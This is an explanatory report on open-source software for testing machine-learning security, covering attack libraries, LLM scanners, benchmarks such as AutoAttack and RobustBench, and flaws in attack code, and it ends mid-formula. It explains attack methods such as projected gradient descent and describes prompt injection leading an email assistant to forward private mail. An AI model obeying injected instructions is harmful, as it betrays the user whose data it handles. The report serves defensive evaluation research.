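# Open-source software for AI security research: licences, release practice and shared code for testing defences

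## What is open-source AI security software, and who makes it?

Open-source AI security software is freely licensed code for attacking and defending machine-learning systems. Researchers, companies and government testers use it to test how well an image classifier, a malware filter or a chatbot withstands deliberate attacks. Shared packages date from about 2016, when a group centred on Pennsylvania State University and Google released CleverHans, a library of attacks on image classifiers. Most of the newer tools target language models, and several large technology companies now own such a tool.

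Code is open source when its licence lets anyone read it, run it for any purpose, change it and pass it on. The non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains the usual full definition. A licence that let only defenders run an attack would not qualify, because it would restrict who could use the code. Programmers call code on such terms source-available. The main projects in this field use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which require users to do little more than keep the copyright and licence notices.

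### Attacks, defences and how to score them

Two systems will serve as examples. One is a classifier that sorts photographs into categories. The other is an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a person's email and can draft, forward and delete messages.

An attack is a procedure that makes a machine-learning system make mistakes, leak data or break its rules. In *secml*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) slightly changed the pixels in a photograph of a race car, and a standard image network labelled it a tiger. The network gave the same label when they changed only the pixels of the licence plate. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice.

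The email assistant faces at least two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a stranger sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them against the user's wishes, perhaps by forwarding private mail.

A defence is a change to the model, or to the system around it, meant to make attacks fail. For the classifier, it might be adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data. For the assistant, it might be a filter on incoming mail, or a rule that the user must confirm before anything leaves the mailbox.

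No defence works against every attacker, so any claim about one needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. The same assistant needs one threat model for a stranger who can only send an email and another for a user who can type anything. Threat models for classifiers are usually divided by what the attacker knows. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, call an attack white-box if the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can still build a substitute model and attack that, and the result often carries over to the real one.

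A reader learns very little from a network's accuracy under attack without knowing the threat model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The same network classified 46% of test images correctly under the paper's strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box attacks. These figures are now only of historical interest.

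Image attacks also need a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the test permits. Without one, the attacker could replace the race car with a picture of a tiger. The most common rule limits each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 in either direction. Researchers write the budget as ε and call this way of measuring the ℓ∞ norm. Text has no such natural measure, because changing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. Tests of assistants therefore tend to limit where the attacker may write and how many tries they get.

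Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when each one is attacked within the budget. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its stated goal. The two often don't add up to 100%. Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 clean photographs right and the attack then flips 440 of those. Robust accuracy is 460 out of 1,000, or 46%. If the tester counts attempts only on the 900 images the classifier first got right, ASR is 440 out of 900, or 49%.

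The main measure for the assistant is normally the attack success rate (ASR). If testers plant 200 hostile emails and the assistant obeys 30, the ASR is 15%. Testers also need to measure how useful the assistant is for ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refused to open any mail would score a perfect 0%.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training adjusts the model to lower the *loss*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. PGD keeps the model fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

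1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed step in its own direction.
4. Clip. If a pixel has strayed outside the budget, put it back at the edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep any version that fools the model.

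Take a single pixel with brightness 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. It may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Say the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient points upward. The first step takes it to 127. The second would take it to 129, so the clipping puts it back at 128, where it stays until the gradient changes sign. The same thing happens to every other pixel at once. In symbols, for an image x with correct label y and a model with parameters θ:

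xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the image, α the step size, and Π the clipping, or "projection", after which the method is named. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "tiger", lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one, "race car".

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method, which needs less computation because it takes only one large step. Running PGD for 50 steps from each of 20 starting points takes 1,000 gradient calculations per image. Mądry and colleagues argued that these extra steps bring PGD close to the best that any attack using only gradients can do. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. Five images is a small sample, and the general claim was a conjecture.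 They conceded that better solutions might exist in isolated spots that the method never reaches. PGD also needs a useful gradient, and a defence can make the gradient misleading or uninformative without making the model any safer.

### Why testing a defence takes an attack

A claim of robustness concerns the worst input within the budget, but nobody can check every input within it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can take 17 settings (the original, and up to 8 steps either way), the number of permitted images has about 3,800 digits. Testers therefore use attacks, which are methods of searching for the worst input.

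A search for a harmful change can fail because the search was poor. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) explain in *Foolbox* that finding the true smallest harmful change is close to impossible in practice, so the available methods are heuristics, and when a heuristic fails it is easy to conclude that the model is robust. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and relying on the most damaging one. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that when a published result shows high accuracy under attack, readers can't tell from the number alone whether the model is strong or the attack was poorly implemented.

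Some defences also need attack code to work. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues set it up, an attack searches for the change to the input that raises the model's loss most, and training adjusts the model to keep that worst-case loss low.

One partial solution, available for some classifiers, is a mathematical certificate, which can show that no input change below a certain size will alter the answer. Nicolae and colleagues include one such method, randomized smoothing, in their library. But the certificate covers only small numerical changes under a particular measure of distance, so it does not protect the email assistant, whose attacker can write anything.

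### Five kinds of software

Most attacks first appear in a single-paper repository, which holds the code, data and scripts for producing one publication's results. Such code tends to be hard to reuse elsewhere. Rauber and colleagues reported that when Foolbox came out, the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or worked with only one deep-learning framework (the software people use to build and train models). Seven years later, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) described a similar problem in *garak*: many attacks on language models needed significant modification before they would run in a general setting.

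An attack library collects many attacks, and sometimes defences, behind one programming interface. It keeps the parts separate so that users can change one without changing the others. In Foolbox, these parts are a model, a criterion for what counts as an error, a way of measuring distance and an attack algorithm. The user supplies all four and gets back an altered input. Melis and colleagues used the same idea to run attacks from CleverHans, written for the TensorFlow framework, against a model built in its rival, PyTorch.

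Libraries also differ in scope. The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) now covers evasion (altering an input, as with the race car), poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (working out facts about the training data from the model's behaviour).

A library leaves its users to decide what to test on. CleverHans, for example, came without test datasets and left users to prepare the data, so two groups could run identical attack code and still produce figures that should not be compared. A benchmark supplies a fixed set of test cases and a harness, which is the code that keeps the data, model settings, attack budget and scoring the same across runs. AgentDojo, released in 2024, is a benchmark for systems very like the email assistant. It gives a model simulated jobs in settings such as a mailbox or a bank account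 and plants hostile instructions in the material the model has to read. The British government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) released Inspect the same year. Inspect is a general framework for writing and running harnesses for language models, including for tests unrelated to security.

Scanners have a more practical purpose. They send a ready-made set of attacks to a model or application and report which ones succeeded. Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a long-established program that sends packets to a network and analyses the replies to discover what is there. garak sends prompts instead, up to thousands in a run, and automatic detectors judge the responses. Before garak, security teams had ART for image systems, but for language models they depended on whatever code researchers chose to publish with their papers. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability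 scanner*, lists jailbreaks, prompt injection and data leakage among the weaknesses the tool now looks for, along with problems such as misinformation that some people would not count as security issues. Promptfoo does similar work for developers, who can scan an application automatically whenever they change it.

These categories overlap. Microsoft's *PyRIT* combines a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for manual testing and a Python framework for building custom attacks. garak has a component called a harness. Asking what someone uses a package for is more useful than debating which category it belongs to.

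AI-driven hacking tools are a separate category, although people often confuse them with the rest. They use a language model to break into ordinary computers, for example by finding an unpatched server and getting inside. The AI is the attacker's instrument rather than the target. An attacker using such a tool against the email assistant's owner might go after the mail server and never send the assistant a message. The confusion is partly due to shared language, since both fields use the term "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does), and garak's developers compare it to Metasploit, a collection of working break-in methods for conventional software. In this report, hacking tools are relevant mainly to the debate about misuse.

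### The main projects and their makers

| Project | Year | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 2016 | Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and others | Library of reference attacks, mainly on image classifiers |
| Foolbox | 2017 | University of Tübingen | Attack library that looks for the smallest harmful change |
| ART | 2018 | IBM Research; now under the Linux Foundation | Broad library of attacks and defences |
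| secml | 2019 | University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One | Attack library that also covers poisoning and older types of model |
| garak | 2023 | Leon Derczynski; now NVIDIA | Scanner for language models |
| PyRIT | 2024 | Microsoft | Red-teaming toolkit for generative AI |
| Promptfoo | 2024 (company founded) | Promptfoo; now part of OpenAI | Testing and scanning of language-model applications |
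| AgentDojo | 2024 | ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs | Benchmark for prompt injection |
| Inspect | 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Framework for building and running evaluations |

Universities, companies and government institutes all make this software, and the balance among them has shifted. Academics wrote or co-wrote three of the four older libraries, and the CleverHans report lists seventeen affiliations for its authors. The fourth, IBM's ART, has since moved to a neutral host, the Linux Foundation AI & Data Foundation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

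Companies became more involved in open-source AI security software when language models arrived. Derczynski first released garak in June 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *Garak (software)*, and the project is now at NVIDIA. Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT in February 2024. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would remain open source under its new owner. The acquisition puts OpenAI in charge of a program that people use to compare its models with those of its competitors.

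Government institutes are the newest makers of this software, though governments had funded such work all along. The US Army Research Laboratory sponsored research behind CleverHans. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, helped fund Foolbox, and the European Union and the Italian ministry of education helped fund secml.

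## How does shared attack code make defence results comparable?

The people who propose a defence usually also run the attack that tests it, so a high score may only reflect a weak attack. Papernot and colleagues built the CleverHans library partly to remove this doubt. Two groups that use its projected gradient descent (PGD) attack run the same code, so neither can score higher because of a bug in its own version of the attack.

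High accuracy under a CleverHans attack does not necessarily mean that a model is robust, although users were told it would. A correctly coded attack can still be poorly suited to a particular model, and the score depends on several choices that users of any library must make themselves.

### What a library leaves open

Two groups can run PGD from the same library and still get scores that aren't comparable, for instance if one uses a perturbation budget of 8 and 10 steps while the other uses a budget of 4 and 100 steps.

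The remedy is to publish the choices along with the score. Rauber and colleagues ask anyone who reports a Foolbox result to state:

- the version number of Foolbox
- the set of input samples
- the set of attacks
- any setting that differs from the default
- the criterion, meaning what counts as a successful attack
- the distance measure

Papernot and colleagues want much the same for CleverHans, plus a description of the model family and of how the authors prepared the data.

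Foolbox's list has no perturbation budget because the 2017 version searched for the smallest change that fooled the model on each image, then averaged those changes. A CleverHans user typically picks a budget first and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose the smallest successful changes to three photographs are 3, 6 and 11 brightness levels. Foolbox would report an average of 6.7. A CleverHans user with a budget of 8 would report a robust accuracy of 33%, since only the third photograph needs a larger change than that. A reader can't work out the robust accuracy from the average alone.

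### Why the version number is part of the result

A bug fix in the library can change a score when nobody has touched the model. Both projects number their releases MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, a common convention that tells programmers how disruptive an update will be. They adapted it differently:

| Change to the library | CleverHans | Foolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs stop working with it | MAJOR | MAJOR |
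| A fix alters benchmark results | MAJOR | MINOR |
| New features | MINOR | MINOR |
| A fix leaves benchmark results alone | PATCH | PATCH |
| Results are comparable within | the same MAJOR | the same MAJOR.MINOR |

CleverHans's developers reasoned that users rely on the library to turn a description of an experiment into a number. If the same description later gives a different number, they treat that as an interface change and raise the MAJOR version. Foolbox's developers kept MAJOR for changes that break programs. A reader may therefore compare results from releases 2.1 and 2.3 of CleverHans, but not from the same releases of Foolbox. Ordinary interface changes also raise MAJOR in CleverHans, so when it rises, users have to check the release notes to learn whether older results still stand.

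Papernot and colleagues recommend using the same release as an earlier paper when comparing results with it, in case a change between versions went unnoticed. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may also preserve an old bug, which could make both scores too high.

### The set of attacks decides the score

The choice of attacks can matter more than anything else on Foolbox's list. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. Attack A succeeds on 400 of those 900 images and attack B on 350. Both succeed on 230, so at least one succeeds on 400 + 350 − 230 = 520.

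| Attacks used | Images broken | Still correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 400 | 500 | 50% |
| B only | 350 | 550 | 55% |
| A and B | 520 | 380 | 38% |

The model is the same in every row. An author who ran only attack B could truthfully publish 55%, and their defence would appear better than that of a competitor who ran both attacks on an equally good model and published 38%.

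The 38% is the figure to report, because a real attacker needs only one method to work. The average of the two attacks, 52.5%, does not correspond to any real attacker. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark that combined many attacks and defences, reported such averages, and Nicholas Carlini criticised it for doing so. RobustBench, a later benchmark, cites his criticism in explaining its own design.

Adding an attack to an evaluation can lower a defence's measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Every published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true value. When two papers use different attacks, their figures may exceed the true values by different, unknown amounts, which makes the defences hard to compare. The obvious solution is for everyone to run the same strong set of attacks.

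### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a set of parameter-free attacks called AutoAttack. Good guidelines for testing defences already existed, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a test that worked without fresh tuning for every defence.

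AutoAttack consists of four attacks:

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It raises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 steps.
2. **APGD-T** uses the same search with a different loss. It tries to push each image into each of nine wrong categories in turn.
3. **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that moves an image into a chosen wrong category, again trying nine.
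4. **Square Attack** is black-box. It makes random changes, looks at the model's output scores and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it needs no gradient, a defence that spoils the gradient doesn't stop it.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The software runs the attacks in order and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break, which saves time without changing the result.

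#### How APGD picks its step size

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size that the tester has to choose. If the steps are too large, the search jumps around a good solution without settling on it, and if they are too small, it may never reach one. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls.

With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the first step size is 16, twice the budget, so the search can cross the whole permitted range. In a 100-step run the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on, at shrinking intervals. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these holds:

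- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either

APGD halves its step size if too few steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For example, at least 15 of the 19 steps between the checkpoints at 22 and 41 must raise the loss. If only 12 do and the step size is still 16, it drops to 8. After halving, the search restarts from the best image so far. APGD also carries over part of each previous movement, a standard technique called momentum.

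Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with APGD leaving an average robust accuracy of 54.0% and the strongest single version of PGD leaving 54.8%. APGD's main benefit is that testers get slightly better results than with a well-tuned PGD, without any tuning.

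#### Why the loss matters too

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. A classifier gives each category a raw score and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it can make an attack that relies on cross-entropy fail. Cross-entropy converts the scores to probabilities, and the correct category's probability gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

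Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), where a logit is a raw score:

DLR = −( z_y − highest other score ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the correct category's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first category is correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 leaves DLR at −0.5. DLR is positive when a wrong category has the highest score. APGD-T uses a variant of this formula that targets a chosen wrong category.

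A network by Atzmon and colleagues appeared much more robust under one attack than under another. It classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under APGD-CE, which would suggest near-perfect robustness, but only 41.2% under APGD-T. Across the 43 models tested, switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.0% to 48.5%.

#### What happened when one test covered everyone

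Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

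Four of the CIFAR-10 results show why testing a defence takes several attacks. In all four, the attacks can change each pixel by at most about 8 brightness levels. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. The networks come from Mądry and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Published |
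|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Zhang and Xu's network was more than 20 points better than Mądry's on the published figures, but more than 7 points worse under the common test. FAB-T failed completely against Xiao's network, and APGD-CE barely lowered the accuracy of Pang's, although other attacks in the set reduced it to zero. In either case, a tester who used only the unsuitable attack would have been badly misled, however well its code was written.

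The comparison is imperfect because some of the original papers tested only part of the standard test set. The choice of images may therefore explain part of a gap, but differences of 30 points are far too large to explain that way.

Fixed settings also reduce the risk of bias. Researchers testing their own defence want a high score, so if they can choose the step size or number of restarts, they may stop tuning the attack too early, even in good faith. AutoAttack fixes these settings, so readers don't have to judge whether the researchers chose them well. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimum test for new defences. It is less automatic for defences that behave randomly, for which they had to modify the attacks, for example by averaging 20 gradient calculations at every step.

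Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and credits its fixed settings, automatic checks that the search has converged and variety of attacks. AutoAttack standardises the attack but leaves the choice of images and budget to the user. The experiments in that paper used 1,024 validation images and several budgets.

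### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides public leaderboards and a collection of downloadable models called the Model Zoo. It also sets the dataset and threat model for each leaderboard, and the attacker always has full knowledge of the network. For CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the limit is 4, and every evaluation uses the same 5,000 images because testing all 50,000 would take too much computation. Another leaderboard limits the overall size of the change (the ℓ2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel. Others cover ordinary damage to images, such as fog, with no attacker involved.

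The maintainers run the standard evaluation themselves instead of accepting the authors' figures. To make that possible, they restrict which defences may enter:

- **The model must have usable gradients.** If a defence makes the gradient zero, for instance by rounding the input, three of AutoAttack's four attacks have little to work with.
- **The same input must always give the same answer.** A random classifier may get an image right on one run and wrong on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
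- **The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or extremely expensive.

In the maintainers' experience, defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder without making the model much safer. The RobustBench website makes an exception for methods with mathematical guarantees. Under the rules, even a good defence of an excluded type can't get a score, and Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this might discourage research on such defences. They accepted gaps in the table to avoid inflated numbers, and promised to relax the rules if standard tests for the excluded types appeared.

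An entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. The maintainers will keep the network private on request, and can temporarily list a model without it, marked as unverified. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower figure beside the AutoAttack score. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, since a black-box attack should not normally succeed on many inputs where they failed. In one early case, extra restarts cut a model's score from 18.5% to 7.4%.

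#### Downloadable models

Before the Model Zoo, researchers usually tested a new attack on two well-known networks per dataset, and Croce and colleagues worried that attacks were becoming specialised to those networks. With a large shared collection, a researcher can hold the model fixed and vary only the attack. In the software's documentation, Croce and colleagues do this with one downloaded network and 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which it classified 46 correctly before any attack. Foolbox's PGD left 29 correct (58%), and two of AutoAttack's four attacks left 26 (52%). The full evaluation of the same network on the complete test set gives 59.5%, so the small sample would have made the network look weaker than it is, even with an incomplete set of attacks.

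The leaderboard compares trained networks rather than defences alone. Gowal and colleagues entered two networks of the same design from the same 2020 paper. The one trained with extra data scores 65.9%, and the other scores 57.1%. A reader who wants to know whether a training method works has to compare entries with similar data and network size. The leaderboard therefore marks entries that used extra data.

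#### Latest entries and how far to trust small gaps

According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source packages, the maintainers published release 1.1.1 of the software in April 2025. When Ecosyste.ms checked the repository that August, the last code change was from 31 March. The newest papers in that release's tables are from 2024. The full leaderboard has a few more models than the Model Zoo.

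In those tables, the best CIFAR-10 network under the ℓ∞ budget is by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), with a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The best entry from 2019 has 59.5%. Both were tested the same way, so the 14-point gain is real progress on that test, although the newer network is also much larger. A CIFAR-10 network with no defence classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly, but 0% under attack. The best ImageNet entry has a robust accuracy of 59.7%, and the best CIFAR-100 entry 42.7%.

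AutoAttack makes random choices, so Croce and colleagues checked whether its scores were repeatable. They tested four models with four random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices). The standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points, far less than the 0.6-point gap between the top two CIFAR-10 entries. A single evaluation took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on one graphics processor.

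Software versions had a larger effect. When the team added ImageNet, the same model's standard accuracy (its accuracy on clean images) shifted by up to 0.16 points between versions of PyTorch and its image library, torchvision. They suspected that small differences in how the software resized images were the cause, and they specified which versions the benchmark must use. They expected the ranking to be unaffected.

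That may hold for most of the table, but not necessarily at the top. On 5,000 images, a shift of 0.16 points is eight images, and the two best ImageNet entries, at 59.68% and 59.56%, are six images apart. The shift was in clean accuracy, and nobody has shown that robust accuracy moves by as much. But in May 2022, when the maintainers removed an unnecessary resizing step from the preprocessing for the leaderboard of damaged ImageNet images, the top two entries swapped places.

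## Do different libraries give the same result for the same attack?

Different libraries often give different results for the same attack. An attack's name fixes its general method, but whoever writes the code has to choose the loss, the number of restarts, the stopping rule and which image to return. Libraries make these choices differently, and some contain bugs. In one large comparison, the same attack scored 91 out of 100 in its inventors' code and 26 in a widely used library.

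### DEEPSEC

An early example is *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), which includes 16 attacks and 13 defences, according to the project's page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*. The team rewrote common methods to fit a single interface. Nicholas Carlini criticised the benchmark for averaging over attacks.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four of the attacks and one of the defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each. All four attacks succeeded less often than they should have:

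| Attack | Success rate in DEEPSEC | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM, a close relative of PGD | 75.6% | 100% | An earlier paper |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | An earlier paper |

The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both figures come from the same network. For BIM and PGD, the networks may have differed.

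Chance does not explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average. Because runs vary this much and DEEPSEC's tables have no error bars, the tables can't support a ranking of attacks that are only a few points apart.

The flawed defence was adversarial training with PGD. The original recipe trains a large network for 83 passes through the data, on attacked images only. DEEPSEC's version mixed in clean images, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes. This version performed worse than a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

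Even with correct code, Ling and colleagues' evaluation would not have been a white-box test, because they computed their attack images on an undefended network and replayed them against each defence. That shows whether attacks transfer from one model to another, but a white-box test has to compute the attack on the defended model itself.

They also tested the defence only on images that had fooled the undefended network, so the set of images differed for each attack. A one-step attack called LLC seemed to succeed 39% of the time against adversarial training, and its stronger, repeated version, ILLC, only 16.3%. But LLC's rate came from 134 images and ILLC's from 1,000, so LLC had fooled the defended network with about 52 images and ILLC with 163.

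Some perturbation budgets were too large to be meaningful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey. DEEPSEC tested budgets up to 0.6, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its attacker did worse with 0.6 than with 0.2. This result can't be right, because an attacker with the larger budget can still make the smaller change.

Carlini (2019) had raised the replay problem on the project's GitHub page that February, in *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*. The repository's owner replied that the paper openly assumed an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defence. The owner added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, that nobody can prove a given adaptive attack is the best, and that users could attack most of the defended models by swapping in a different model file.

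The owner was right that adaptive attacks depend on skill, but even a standard attack needs direct access to the defended model in a white-box test. The owner also did not explain why the attack code was weak. Carlini replied that the abstract and conclusions should state such an important limit. He said a conference speaker had already cited DEEPSEC as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

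Carlini wrote that CleverHans already had correct versions of the methods he checked, and that the DEEPSEC team had not compared its code with them. He advised readers to use DEEPSEC's main results only as evidence about replayed attacks. Ecosyste.ms dates DEEPSEC's last code change to 21 May 2019, the same month as his critique. Fifteen issues were still open when the site last checked, in August 2024.

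### One flaw in four libraries

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in CleverHans returned the last image of the search, even if that image failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. ART, Foolbox and the PyTorch library Torchattacks had the same flaw.

An invented six-step run shows the effect. The "lead" is the score for the correct category, "race car", minus the highest other score. The classifier is wrong when the lead is negative.

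| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of "race car" | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fooled? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |

The attack succeeded at steps 3 and 4, then overshot. The tester records a failure if the code returns the last image, from step 6, but a success if it returns the best image, from step 4.

Suppose the classifier labels all 100 test images correctly before any attack. The last image of the search fools it in 50 cases, and in 12 others only an earlier image does. A tester who checks only the last image reports a robust accuracy of 50%, although the attack reduced it to 38%. This error can only make a defence look better than it is.

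The effect of not returning the best image an attack finds depends on the defence. In tests on 100 images each, it made no difference for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one. But it hid successful attacks on 23% of the images for a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the loss vary sharply between neighbouring images. The original test measured that defence's robust accuracy at 67%, so returning the best image should have lowered it to about 44%. Pintor and colleagues lowered it to 9%, but they also ran more steps and averaged the loss over many nearby points.

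A related problem is that AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails. This does no harm when testers attack the model directly, but some testers attack a substitute model and then try the resulting images on the real one. Some of the images they try are therefore unaltered originals.

Pintor and colleagues found the flaw in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. They thought earlier versions probably had it too, and wanted researchers to retest every defence evaluated with this code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) still described returning the last image as typical of many implementations, but did not say whether any of the four libraries had changed. Users of a newer release should therefore check whether it still has the flaw. They can also avoid the problem by wrapping the attack in a function that records every image the attack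 tries and keeps the best.

#### Six automatic checks

Pintor and colleagues turned this check and five others into automatic tests for a failing attack:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image shift the loss by an average of 10% or more |
| Silent success | The returned image fails, but an earlier one fooled the model |
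| Incomplete optimisation | In the last 10 steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change |

The unconstrained check works because an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image could succeed by turning it into a picture of something else. If the attack still fails, its search is faulty.

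The checks can also detect poor attack settings. One defence, which combines several networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% after 10 steps of PGD and 0% after 100 steps, though a report could accurately describe either test as using PGD. The 10-step attack failed the incomplete-optimisation check for every image.

Pintor and colleagues also tested six newer networks, most of them from RobustBench, with the two versions of APGD, the self-tuning form of PGD in AutoAttack. For every network, the unconstrained check failed on at least two of the ten images tried, and the team called all six evaluations unreliable, which may be too strong. The result shows that the search sometimes gets stuck and that another attack might do better, but not that the published scores are wrong. Passing all six checks also doesn't prove that a model is robust.

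### How AttackBench compares implementations

Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, counting an attack separately for each norm. The code came from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, AdvLib and DeepRobust) and from the attacks' inventors. The team ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 of them on four ImageNet networks.

Each implementation kept its default settings, with few exceptions, and could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Each step of a simple attack uses a forward pass to compute the model's answer and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the attack gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and cut off the gradient when they ran out. It also kept the best image found, so the last-image flaw can't explain differences in the results.

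Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at up to ten budgets per image to compare it with attacks that look for the smallest change. They doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success until they had a range containing the smallest budget that worked, then narrowed that range.

They scored the results with a measure called *optimality*. For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any implementation had found, and treated these changes as the work of a single "best known attack". They then plotted robust accuracy against the budget ε. A stronger attack has a lower curve, with less area under it:

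optimality = ( ρ · ε₀ − A ) / ( ρ · ε₀ − A* )

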